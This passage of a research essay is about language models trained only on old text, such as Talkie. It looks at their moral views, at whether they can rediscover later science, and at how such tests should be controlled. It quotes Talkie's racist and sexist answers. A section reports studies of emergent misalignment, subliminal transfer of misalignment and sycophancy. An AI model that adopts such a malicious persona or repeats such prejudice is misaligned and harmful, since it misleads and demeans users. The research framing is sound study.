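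Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12. For example, Talkie answered that smacking a misbehaving child is justifiable because it prevents worse behaviour, and that marriages between people of different races would be unhappy. The 10 of 12 result doesn't show how often the two models disagree on moral questions in general, because the researchers chose contested subjects, and for the General Social Survey they started from the questions where opinion had changed most. They also made GPT-5.5 choose a side, because it had avoided doing so in 94 of its first 300 answers.

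They then compared Talkie's answers with the original results for the eight questions that came from Gallup. Talkie's answers matched the public's on five. Coin flips would match at least that many 36 per cent of the time, so this is hardly any evidence that Talkie reflects public opinion. Without the abortion question, where the 1962 poll asked about a specific case, Talkie matched on five of seven, which coin flips would equal or beat 23 per cent of the time.

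The comparison with polls isn't good evidence against Talkie either. Gallup began polling in 1935, and some of the questions date from the 1960s. Where Talkie disagrees with a poll, the model may be wrong about 1930, or Americans may have changed their minds before the poll was taken. Yakura and colleagues account for this by treating the comparison as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test against the opinion of its own era.

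The answers were also sensitive to wording. When a sentence began "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", Talkie completed it as if it were about childbirth, so the researchers had to add the word "deliberately". Their paper describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning in one place and as instruction-tuned in another, so it is unclear which version of Talkie they used. The difference matters because the tuned version learned partly from Claude's ratings.

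Even with perfect polls from 1930, a tester would have to check whether Talkie's answers reflect that year or a mixture of earlier ones. Underwood and colleagues point out that a model trained on old text will not necessarily learn the differences within that text. Norms can change a lot in a few decades. British women could not vote in parliamentary elections in 1900, but by 1928 they could vote on the same terms as men. A model that blended the whole period would be wrong about both dates. A tester could ask the same question for 1890, 1910 and 1930 and see whether the answers follow the reforms.

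### Whose norms they are

Polay and colleagues asked Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It answered that it would not, and added that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. Another answer described women as intellectually inferior to men. Polay and colleagues object that such answers are offensive and could also mislead users about the past. The website presents Talkie as a model "from 1930", so a casual user may think everybody held these views at the time, when Polay and colleagues believe they were largely those of a white elite.

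The main point is right, though "largely" may go too far, since plenty of white people outside any elite believed the same things. W. E. B. Du Bois had been arguing the opposite in the magazine *The Crisis* since 1910, and millions of Black Americans who never published anything had views on who should teach whose children. Talkie's answers will tend to reflect the majority view among people who got into print.

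A single answer doesn't show how strong the tendency is. A researcher would need to ask the question many times in several wordings and find out how often each side appears in the training text. Outsiders can't do the second part because Talkie's training text isn't public. Polay and colleagues call for its release and want archivists and historians to help design such models from the start instead of testing them afterwards.

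Polay and colleagues also criticise Talkie's lack of safeguards. After the release, the developers added a second model that flags some messages and hides them behind a button, but Talkie itself has not been trained to avoid bigoted answers. The developers said such training would bias the model. Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of texts had already biased it.

Both sides have a point, and they want the model for different purposes. Training Talkie to reject racism would have made it more suitable for the public, but useless for testing whether a model with a 1930 cutoff can work out the case against segregation, because its developers would have supplied the conclusion. A filter outside the model avoids this problem because it does not change the parameters. The warning that Polay and colleagues want, that an answer is at best a narrow view of the past, would not interfere with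 the test either.

Talkie's developers affected its manners in other ways, by using old reference books and feedback from Claude in post-training. The four books whose title pages they show date from 1859 to 1914, and etiquette manuals describe how people ought to behave, which can be very different from how they did behave. A courteous answer from the conversational version could therefore reflect the norms of 1859, 1930 or 2026. The base model is better for studying norms, though it is harder to question.

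Talking to Talkie changed what people believed about the past. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. Their ratings of people today barely changed.

How much of an improvement that is, if any, depends on Talkie's accuracy. The participants had mostly seen its output on race, sex and punishment, and Yakura and colleagues accept that this may have caused part of the change in participants' beliefs about kindness and honesty. If Talkie exaggerates the prejudices of 1930, some participants will have replaced one mistaken picture of the past with another.

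### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Researchers can also study a vintage model's values by fine-tuning it. Two odd effects of fine-tuning have attracted a lot of attention. In both, the model learns more than its new training examples seem to contain.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with other training data, with reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. Evans, who worked on the original discovery, reported in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that base models show it too.

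One explanation is that the model learns to play a bad character and then keeps playing it in other contexts. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that sometimes identified with a "bad boy persona" before it misbehaved.

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that has no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "teacher" model that prefers owls and writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread in the same way, so removing visibly bad examples from a model's training data may not be enough to prevent it.

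The models in these experiments were all trained on modern text, which is full of stories about computers that turn against people. Perhaps a model goes bad so readily because it has read so much about AI going bad. Levine and colleagues ask how much of what researchers know about language models applies only to those trained on web text, and testing a vintage model is a good way to find out.

In October 2026, researchers reportedly reproduced both effects in Talkie, using fine-tuning data suited to its period. If the result holds up, neither effect depends on text about modern AI. Older stories about artificial beings could still be responsible. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out nearly all of humanity, reached English readers in the 1920s.

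The data has to suit the period. The original experiment worked because GPT-4o could recognize that the code was unsafe. Talkie can barely write a line of Python, so it would not distinguish code with a security flaw from any other code. Bad medical advice is a better choice, but it has to be advice that people in 1930 knew was bad. People in the 1920s bought radium water as a tonic, so a model trained on the advertisements might treat a recommendation to drink it as ordinary health advice, even though it looks malicious to us. Advice to bandage a wound with dirty rags would work better. Modern examples would also teach the model modern facts and phrases, so a researcher could no longer tell which part of the training had changed its behaviour.

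Sequences of numbers need less adapting, but the teacher should be another copy of Talkie, because *Subliminal Learning* reports that the effect depends on the teacher and student having similar base models. Claude has a different base model, so it probably did not pass on hidden traits in this way during Talkie's post-training, though its ratings and its side of the conversations could still influence Talkie openly.

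A modern judge would mark Talkie's answer about the Black professor as misaligned even before fine-tuning. Researchers measuring misalignment in a vintage model therefore have to compare its answers before and after fine-tuning, preferably on questions where people in 1930 and people today would agree, such as whether to cheat a widow out of her savings.

If emergent misalignment does appear in Talkie, old text was enough to give the model some general pattern of bad behaviour that a few narrow examples can strengthen. That result would concern norms from before the cutoff, but the same method could test later ones. A researcher could fine-tune Talkie on a few dozen cases in which druggists and bankers may not pass on their customers' details, then ask it about a telephone operator who overhears a call. Talkie should answer that the operator may not repeat the call if it has learned the general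 principle, but it would have no particular answer if it has learned only a rule about druggists and bankers.

### Rules given in the prompt

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a vintage model can apply a later norm from its prompt. The closest evidence is incidental and discouraging. Yakura and colleagues found that Talkie often gave circular reasons for its moral judgments, so they added an instruction to avoid this. Talkie kept giving circular reasons, and words from the instruction began to appear in its answers. Changing the form of the sentence solved the problem, since Talkie tended to repeat the judgment as the reason after "because" but not after "The reason is that".

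A model like Talkie might fail the druggist question because it can't follow instructions. To check for this, a tester should include an equally complicated rule that was familiar in 1930, such as that a lawyer may not act for both sides in a dispute. If Talkie applied the familiar rule but ignored the one about customers' details, the norm's novelty would be a plausible reason. If it ignored both, the tester couldn't tell whether novelty mattered.

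Talkie learned something from examples in the Python experiment, so five short worked cases with the right verdicts might succeed where a bare rule fails. Some of the verdicts would need to be "yes", or the model could do well by forbidding everything.

### Arriving at a later norm

No one appears to have tested this directly in a vintage model either. The closest test is probably ProgressGym, a set of data, models and tasks that Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024. It covers the thirteenth to the twenty-first centuries, and one of its tasks is to predict how values will change next. But its historical models are versions of Meta's Llama 3 with further training on old text, so they could predict the twentieth century correctly by recalling what Llama 3 had already learned about it.

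People have sometimes worked out a norm long before their society accepted it. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, because it harmed nobody. He didn't publish it, and it first appeared in full in 1978, eleven years after England and Wales changed the law. Bentham reached his view without any later knowledge, by applying a principle that many of his contemporaries accepted in other cases but would not apply to this one.

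A tester can ask a model to do the same. The tester asks whether the law should forbid acts that harm nobody, then asks about a particular act that was illegal in 1930, then points out any conflict between the two answers and sees how the model responds. Yakura and colleagues report that some participants who talked to Talkie tried this on their own, challenging it about the gap between its support for equality in general and its judgments about particular groups. The researchers used these conversations as background and did not score Talkie's replies.

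A scored version would have to account for arguments that were already in print. By 1930, several writers had argued for changing the law on homosexuality, and opponents of the death penalty had been making their case since Cesare Beccaria's book of 1764, so a model could repeat either argument from memory. The scoring would also have to account for models that agree with whatever the user says. The tester can check whether Talkie does this by objecting to a judgment that people still share today, which Talkie should give up just as easily if it is only agreeing with the user.

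The larger difficulty is deciding which answers are right. General relativity could be checked against the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, but there is no such measurement for a norm, and later agreement is a poor substitute. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people whom a state considered "feeble-minded", and by the early 1930s more than half of the American states had laws allowing it. If a tester in 1930 had tested whether a model with a 1900 cutoff could arrive at later norms, endorsing these laws would have counted as a success. Nearly everyone now regards them as a serious wrong. A tester today could make a similar mistake by treating some norm of 2026 as the right answer.

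Forecasting which norms a society will adopt is a separate task from judging which norms are better. The forecasts concern matters of fact, so the Brier score works for them as well as it does for forecasts of wars. The tester could collect every demand that reform societies published in 1929 and ask the model how likely each was to become law within 20 years. The list would include national old-age pensions, which the United States adopted in 1935, and a calendar of thirteen equal months, which the League of Nations considered but no country adopted. A model that gave the pensions a much higher probability would show some ability to predict where opinion was going, though it might still rate the calendar as the better proposal.

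People have to read a model's arguments to judge whether it has reasoned well about a norm. They could at least do this without knowing which answers came from the vintage model. The set could also include some arguments that reach today's conclusions for bad reasons, since high marks for those would show that readers were rewarding agreement rather than good reasoning.

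## What success or failure in such tests can show

A right answer from a vintage model is evidence of reasoning only to the extent that the model was unlikely to give it without reasoning. Bayes's rule can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

### How far a right answer should move us

Take the hypothesis that a model can reach a certain discovery by reasoning from older material. In odds form, the rule is

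odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | the model can do it) ÷ P(pass | it cannot).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has the ability, which is odds of 1 to 9. A model with the ability would pass the test 80 per cent of the time, and leakage or hints would let a model without it pass 20 per cent of the time. A pass is then four times as likely if the model has the ability, so it moves the sceptic's odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If leakage or hints would produce a pass only 1 per cent of the time, a pass is 80 times as likely if the model has the ability, and the odds become 80 to 9, or about 90 per cent.

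The model's answer is the same in both cases, but the sceptic remains doubtful in the first and is nearly convinced in the second. Someone who started at even odds would end up 80 per cent confident in the first case and 99 per cent confident in the second.

Passing a second test, on another discovery, would multiply the odds by 4 again and raise the sceptic's estimate to 64 per cent, but only if the two passes are independent. If one misdated physics textbook in the training data could supply both answers, the second pass adds very little evidence.

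The most important number is therefore how often a model without the ability being tested would pass. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this for a rediscovery test.

### Other routes to a right answer

A model can get the answer from later text that leaked into its training data or from a prompt that reveals too much, and both happened with Machina Mirabilis. The answer can also be built into the system's design. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of the Automated Mathematician, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s. It combined simple ideas, kept the interesting results, and reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but many of its concepts turned out to be implicit in how Lenat had written mathematics into the program.

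An idea may also have been in circulation before its official discovery. Larmor and Lorentz had the equations of special relativity before Einstein. In 1900, Henri Poincaré explained Lorentz's time variable as the time moving clocks would show if people set them by exchanging light signals, which is close to Einstein's argument. According to Djajadikerta, Poincaré reached much of the same mathematics as Einstein but was unwilling to give up the aether. A model with a 1904 cutoff and French in its training text could produce most of special relativity by paraphrasing Poincaré.

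In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. When several people reach the same idea within a few years, the ideas it builds on were probably in print and the problem was probably well known. A model that reaches it too may have reasoned well, but it has done what several people of the time could do. Such discoveries make good early tests because a capable model ought to manage a step that two or three people managed. Failing one is therefore more informative than failing to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

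Picking the best of many answers can make even a clean test nearly uninformative. In the earlier example of the light quantum, the chance of at least one accidental success in 100 answers was 87 per cent. Even if a model with the ability were certain to pass, it would be only 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15, times as likely to pass as a model without it. A pass should therefore raise the sceptic's estimate that the model has the ability from 10 per cent to about 11.

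The discarded answers are evidence too. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, consider statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If a share γ of the model's output in this region is true, it makes on average

γ ÷ (1 − γ)

discoveries for every falsehood. At γ = 0.1, that is one discovery for every nine false statements. A tester who publishes the one should publish the nine as well. The formula also suggests a check for leaks. If a vintage model made many correct conjectures about questions that were wide open at its cutoff, and hardly any wrong ones, memory would be a better explanation than insight. This check doesn't work in mathematics, where a model can prove a conjecture before reporting it.

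### Why a failure proves little

GPT-1900's failures are only weak evidence about better models, as another example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the sceptic gives a 10 per cent chance that a large, well-trained language model could make the discovery. A model as small as GPT-1900 might pass 2 per cent of the time if that is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. A failure then multiplies the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.99, which lowers the sceptic's estimate from 10 per cent to 9.9. If the tested model were strong enough to raise the first pass rate to 80 per cent, a failure would lower the estimate to about 2 per cent.

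A model might fail because it is too small, but also because its training text is noisy or its post-training is weak. Luo and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to recall a fact it was trained on. A tester should therefore ask for a discovery only after checking that the model can explain each ingredient of it and solve ordinary textbook problems of its period.

The old text may also lack the necessary observation. Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London, found that they were most common in low-lying districts, and blamed bad air. The true cause was dirty water, but Farr had organised the records around air. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on such records would have predicted the next outbreak well without discovering that a waterborne microbe caused the disease. This is a fair argument about a model trained only on Farr's tables,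 but a language model with an 1850 cutoff would have an advantage, because John Snow had argued in print in 1849 that cholera spread through water.

A model may reason well and still fail such a test. Lorentz's theory and Einstein's initially explained the known experiments about equally well. A model with a 1905 cutoff that defended Lorentz would fail the test, but many good physicists of the time would have given the same answer.

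### What "novel" can mean

A model's result may be called novel because it is absent from the training data, because it is not a recombination of what is there, or because people at the time would not have reached it. A result can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Levine and colleagues give three examples of targets they hope Talkie could reach, all from after its cutoff: Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and used it to prove that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every statement of logic, whether it is provable.

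Uzunoglu and colleagues define a discovery as a true statement that the training data does not include. Turing's proof was certainly absent from text published before 1931, so a model trained only on that text would make a discovery in this sense if it produced the proof. A knowledge cutoff can guarantee novelty only in this sense, which is a weak standard, because the product of two particular eight-digit numbers is probably absent from the training data too, and nobody would call it a discovery.

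Whether Turing's proof was a recombination depends on what counts as a part. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed the problem in a 1928 textbook, and Georg Cantor had published a diagonal argument in 1891. Turing modeled his machine on a clerk working through a sum on squared paper, which was a familiar sight. If these count as parts, the proof recombines old material, as does nearly everything else in science.

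*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) uses this sense of "novel" when it objects that language models recombine what they have trained on, whereas special relativity required abandoning the existing framework. But a program given a list of 20 assumptions could try all 1,350 ways of dropping one, two or three of them. Einstein's step was hard because physicists took a single true time for granted, so nobody had listed it as an assumption. To test whether a model's answer is novel in this sense, someone would have to specify the parts and the permitted ways of combining them before seeing the answer.

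Turing's result was not novel by the last standard. Alonzo Church published a proof of the same conclusion by a different method a few months earlier, and Emil Post independently described a very similar machine in the same year. But all three wrote after Kurt Gödel published the incompleteness theorems in 1931, and Turing had learned of these from lectures in Cambridge. A model with Talkie's cutoff would not have the theorems to draw on, so it would have done more than any of the three if it reached Turing's result.

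In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nobody had found a disproof in the 80 years since, so there was none in the training data. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, whom Zhang Jiaxin quotes, calls the result a real conceptual advance that still brings together ideas already in the mathematical literature. A model can therefore recombine existing ideas and still produce something that no person had managed. To judge whether AI can advance science, it seems more useful to compare its results with what people could do than to ask whether they recombine existing ideas.

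### Controls

Each of these controls removes a particular explanation for a pass or a failure.

| Control | Explanation it helps to exclude | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a range of cutoffs before and after the discovery | The prompt alone produces the answer, or the idea was already in print | Checking for leaks and testing trading strategies |
| The same question with fewer and fewer hints | The tester supplied the discovery | Suggested, but apparently not run in full |
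| A modern twin | The question is too hard, or badly put, for any model of this size | Standard tests and the Python test |
| Theories that later proved false | The model or the judge accepts anything that sounds like new physics | Modern systems |
| Predictions and a pass mark registered in advance | The tester chose the best answer or moved the pass mark | Modern models in invented worlds |
| Blind grading by historians | The graders rewarded the answer they knew to be right | Experts have judged period style blind, but not discoveries |

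Testing models with a range of cutoffs is the most informative, because it helps to estimate the missing number in Bayes's rule. Suppose a tester gives the photoelectric prompt to four such models of equal size. The pass rates in this example are invented.

| Cutoff | If the prompt does the work | If the model uses the science of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 20% | 1% |
| 1895 | 21% | 3% |
| 1904 | 22% | 15% |
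| 1910 | 60% | 60% |

Text published by 1850 contains nothing about electrons or Planck's work, so an 1850 model's passes must come from the prompt, from later text that leaked into its training data, or from old ideas such as Newton's particles of light. In the first pattern, the 1904 model does hardly better than the 1850 model, so its 22 per cent is no evidence of discovery. In the second, something published between 1895 and 1904 made a large difference. The tester would then search the text from those nine years to see whether it contained the answer itself or only the ideas needed to reach it. Recall of Einstein's 1905 paper would explain the jump by 1910.

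Evans's forking method would let such a set be trained with less compute. Some suitable models already exist, such as GPT-1900, GPT-1905 and the Ranke-4B series. The Ranke-4B cutoffs fall before and after the discoveries of the neutron and nuclear fission. But no one appears to have published such a comparison for any discovery.

Evans also suggested giving a model hints towards an insight to see whether it can fill in the rest. A tester can measure how much a hint contributes in bits:

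contribution = log₂ P(answer | with the hint) − log₂ P(answer | without it)

If a model gives the right answer once in a million attempts without hints and once in ten with them, the hints supplied 16.6 of the 19.9 bits needed to make the right answer certain. Reporting these figures describes the result more fairly than saying that the model succeeded or failed.

A modern twin mainly helps explain the vintage model's failures. The twin's training data includes the light quantum, so if it also fails the photoelectric prompt, the cause is probably the prompt or the size of the model, and the vintage model's failure means little. If the twin passes, the vintage model more likely failed because it lacks later knowledge, though noisy transcription of its training text could also be the cause.

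### Decoys and judges

Testing a model on false theories can expose faults in both the model and the judge that grades its answers. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists reported seeing it. In 1904 Robert Wood secretly removed a vital prism from Blondlot's apparatus during a demonstration, and the observers still reported seeing the rays. A tester could write up the N-ray reports in the same way as the photoelectric effect and ask the model which assumption of physics has to fail. If the model proposes new physics as readily for N-rays as for the photoelectric effect, and the judge marks both answers equally highly, neither is distinguishing discoveries from mistakes.

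The supposed planet Vulcan provides a better test for hindsight. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan, to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. His reasoning was equally good both times. A model with an 1840 cutoff that received both sets of observations should therefore propose a planet for each. If it proposed a planet for Uranus but a new law of gravity for Mercury, that would suggest its training data included later text.

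*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows that an empty answer can pass a reasonable test. One way to simplify a physical system is to find a few quantities that predict their own future. The paper replaces the whole state of a system with the number zero, which predicts its own future perfectly but describes nothing. This passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but it failed a second test every time, which checked whether the simplified version preserved chosen measurements.

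Besides decoys, a rediscovery test needs an independent check, such as a numerical prediction that the judge did not use in grading. In another experiment, a test for interpreting parts of a neural network rejected all 16 decoys, but an independent check supported only 45 per cent of the interpretations the test accepted.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Dong Zhang, 2026) is a good example of registering a study in advance. Zhang locked the plans before testing three commercial models on invented or abandoned physics, including a world where force equals mass times velocity. Each model had to find rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and review its own work, with a fresh session for every stage. Two language models judged each stage, and a person decided when the two judges disagreed by more than 25 per cent.

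The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the force world, 6 of 15 under Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in a harder world with four areas of physics. In the harder world, they nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount because they reverted to standard physics. When they reviewed their own work, they missed earlier errors at least two thirds of the time.

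Dong Zhang's finding about the judges matters most for vintage models. A judge that was reliable for one kind of physics was not necessarily reliable for another, so a model that grades modern physics well may not be able to grade an argument about the aether.

Historians could judge a model's proposals better, but they also know which ideas succeeded. To reduce the effect of this hindsight, researchers could mix the model's proposals with real ones from the period, including forgotten failures, put them all in similar prose, and ask the historians which deserved further work in 1904. They would recognise Einstein's proposal at once, so less famous discoveries would make better tests.

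### From small old models to frontier models

A clean success by a small vintage model would be good evidence about larger ones. If a model with 13 billion parameters could reach a discovery from old books, a stronger model trained in a similar way probably could too. A failure would be weaker evidence, because frontier models have far more text to learn from, extensive training on problems with checkable answers, and tools for calculation and search. Any of these might make the difference.

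One could try to close the gap by extrapolating. Levine and colleagues found that vintage models improve slowly at Python as they grow, and a series of sizes could show whether the same holds for rediscovery. But the supply of old text limits how far the series can go. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about

6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, which gives roughly 2 × 10²² for Talkie. At Talkie's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a model of 50 billion parameters and take 3 × 10²³ operations, about 15 times as many. Even that would only match the original ChatGPT, by Levine and colleagues' estimate. Text in more languages would help, and they call it a high priority.

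Evans suggests having a weaker vintage model paraphrase old documents, so that each fact appears more often in the training data. But the paraphrases can't add observations that nobody made, and any mistakes in them also become training data.

There is another possible cost. Uzunoglu and colleagues link discovery to "monofacts", statements that appear exactly once in the training data. The monofact rate μ is the number of these divided by the number of documents. It estimates how much of the truth the sample has missed, which a well-calibrated model should reflect by giving some probability to statements it has never seen. Leaving out a small sampling term, their upper limit is

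P(discovery) ≤ β × (μ + calibration error),

where β is the highest chance of being true that any of the plausible unseen statements has. If μ is 0.3, β is 0.1 and calibration is perfect, at most 3 per cent of the model's statements will be discoveries.

In one study, models trained on materials science and genetics with different monofact rates had to produce the exact chemical formula or DNA change in results published after the models' training cutoffs. Higher monofact rates consistently led to more discoveries, but the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

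The theory counts statements by meaning, so a paraphrase is a repeat. If a developer paraphrased every document twice, no monofacts would be left. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it assumes that documents are independent samples. A missing chemical formula is also a much smaller discovery than relativity. Still, paraphrasing might make a vintage model more fluent but less likely to generate anything new. Training two small models, one with the paraphrases and one without, would test this with little compute.

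Evans also suggests letting a vintage model pass some of its work to a modern one, which might help more. A model that has the right idea about gravity but can't do the algebra would then not fail for that reason. An ordinary algebra program would be safer than a modern language model, which might recognise the equations and complete the theory itself.

Researchers can also test stronger models directly. *InquiTree* (2026) tests AI agents on research problems from 30 papers and treats those published after a model's cutoff as new to it. The agents did worse on these, and the paper concludes that success on standard benchmarks is often interpolation. But the later papers may have been harder, and one of the models was DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ends in July 2024.

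Progress on open problems is stronger evidence, because no answer exists that could have leaked into the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that during their work, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and to a solution of the equations of fluid flow that breaks down in finite time. No result from a vintage model could be stronger evidence than these that AI can produce new mathematics.

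Vintage models remain useful for answering questions that tests on open problems can't. The decisive observation for a new physical theory may take decades, but the observations needed to test a theory from 1915 have already been made. Researchers could also retrain a model without a particular book or decade of text to see what a discovery depended on, though this is affordable only for a small model.
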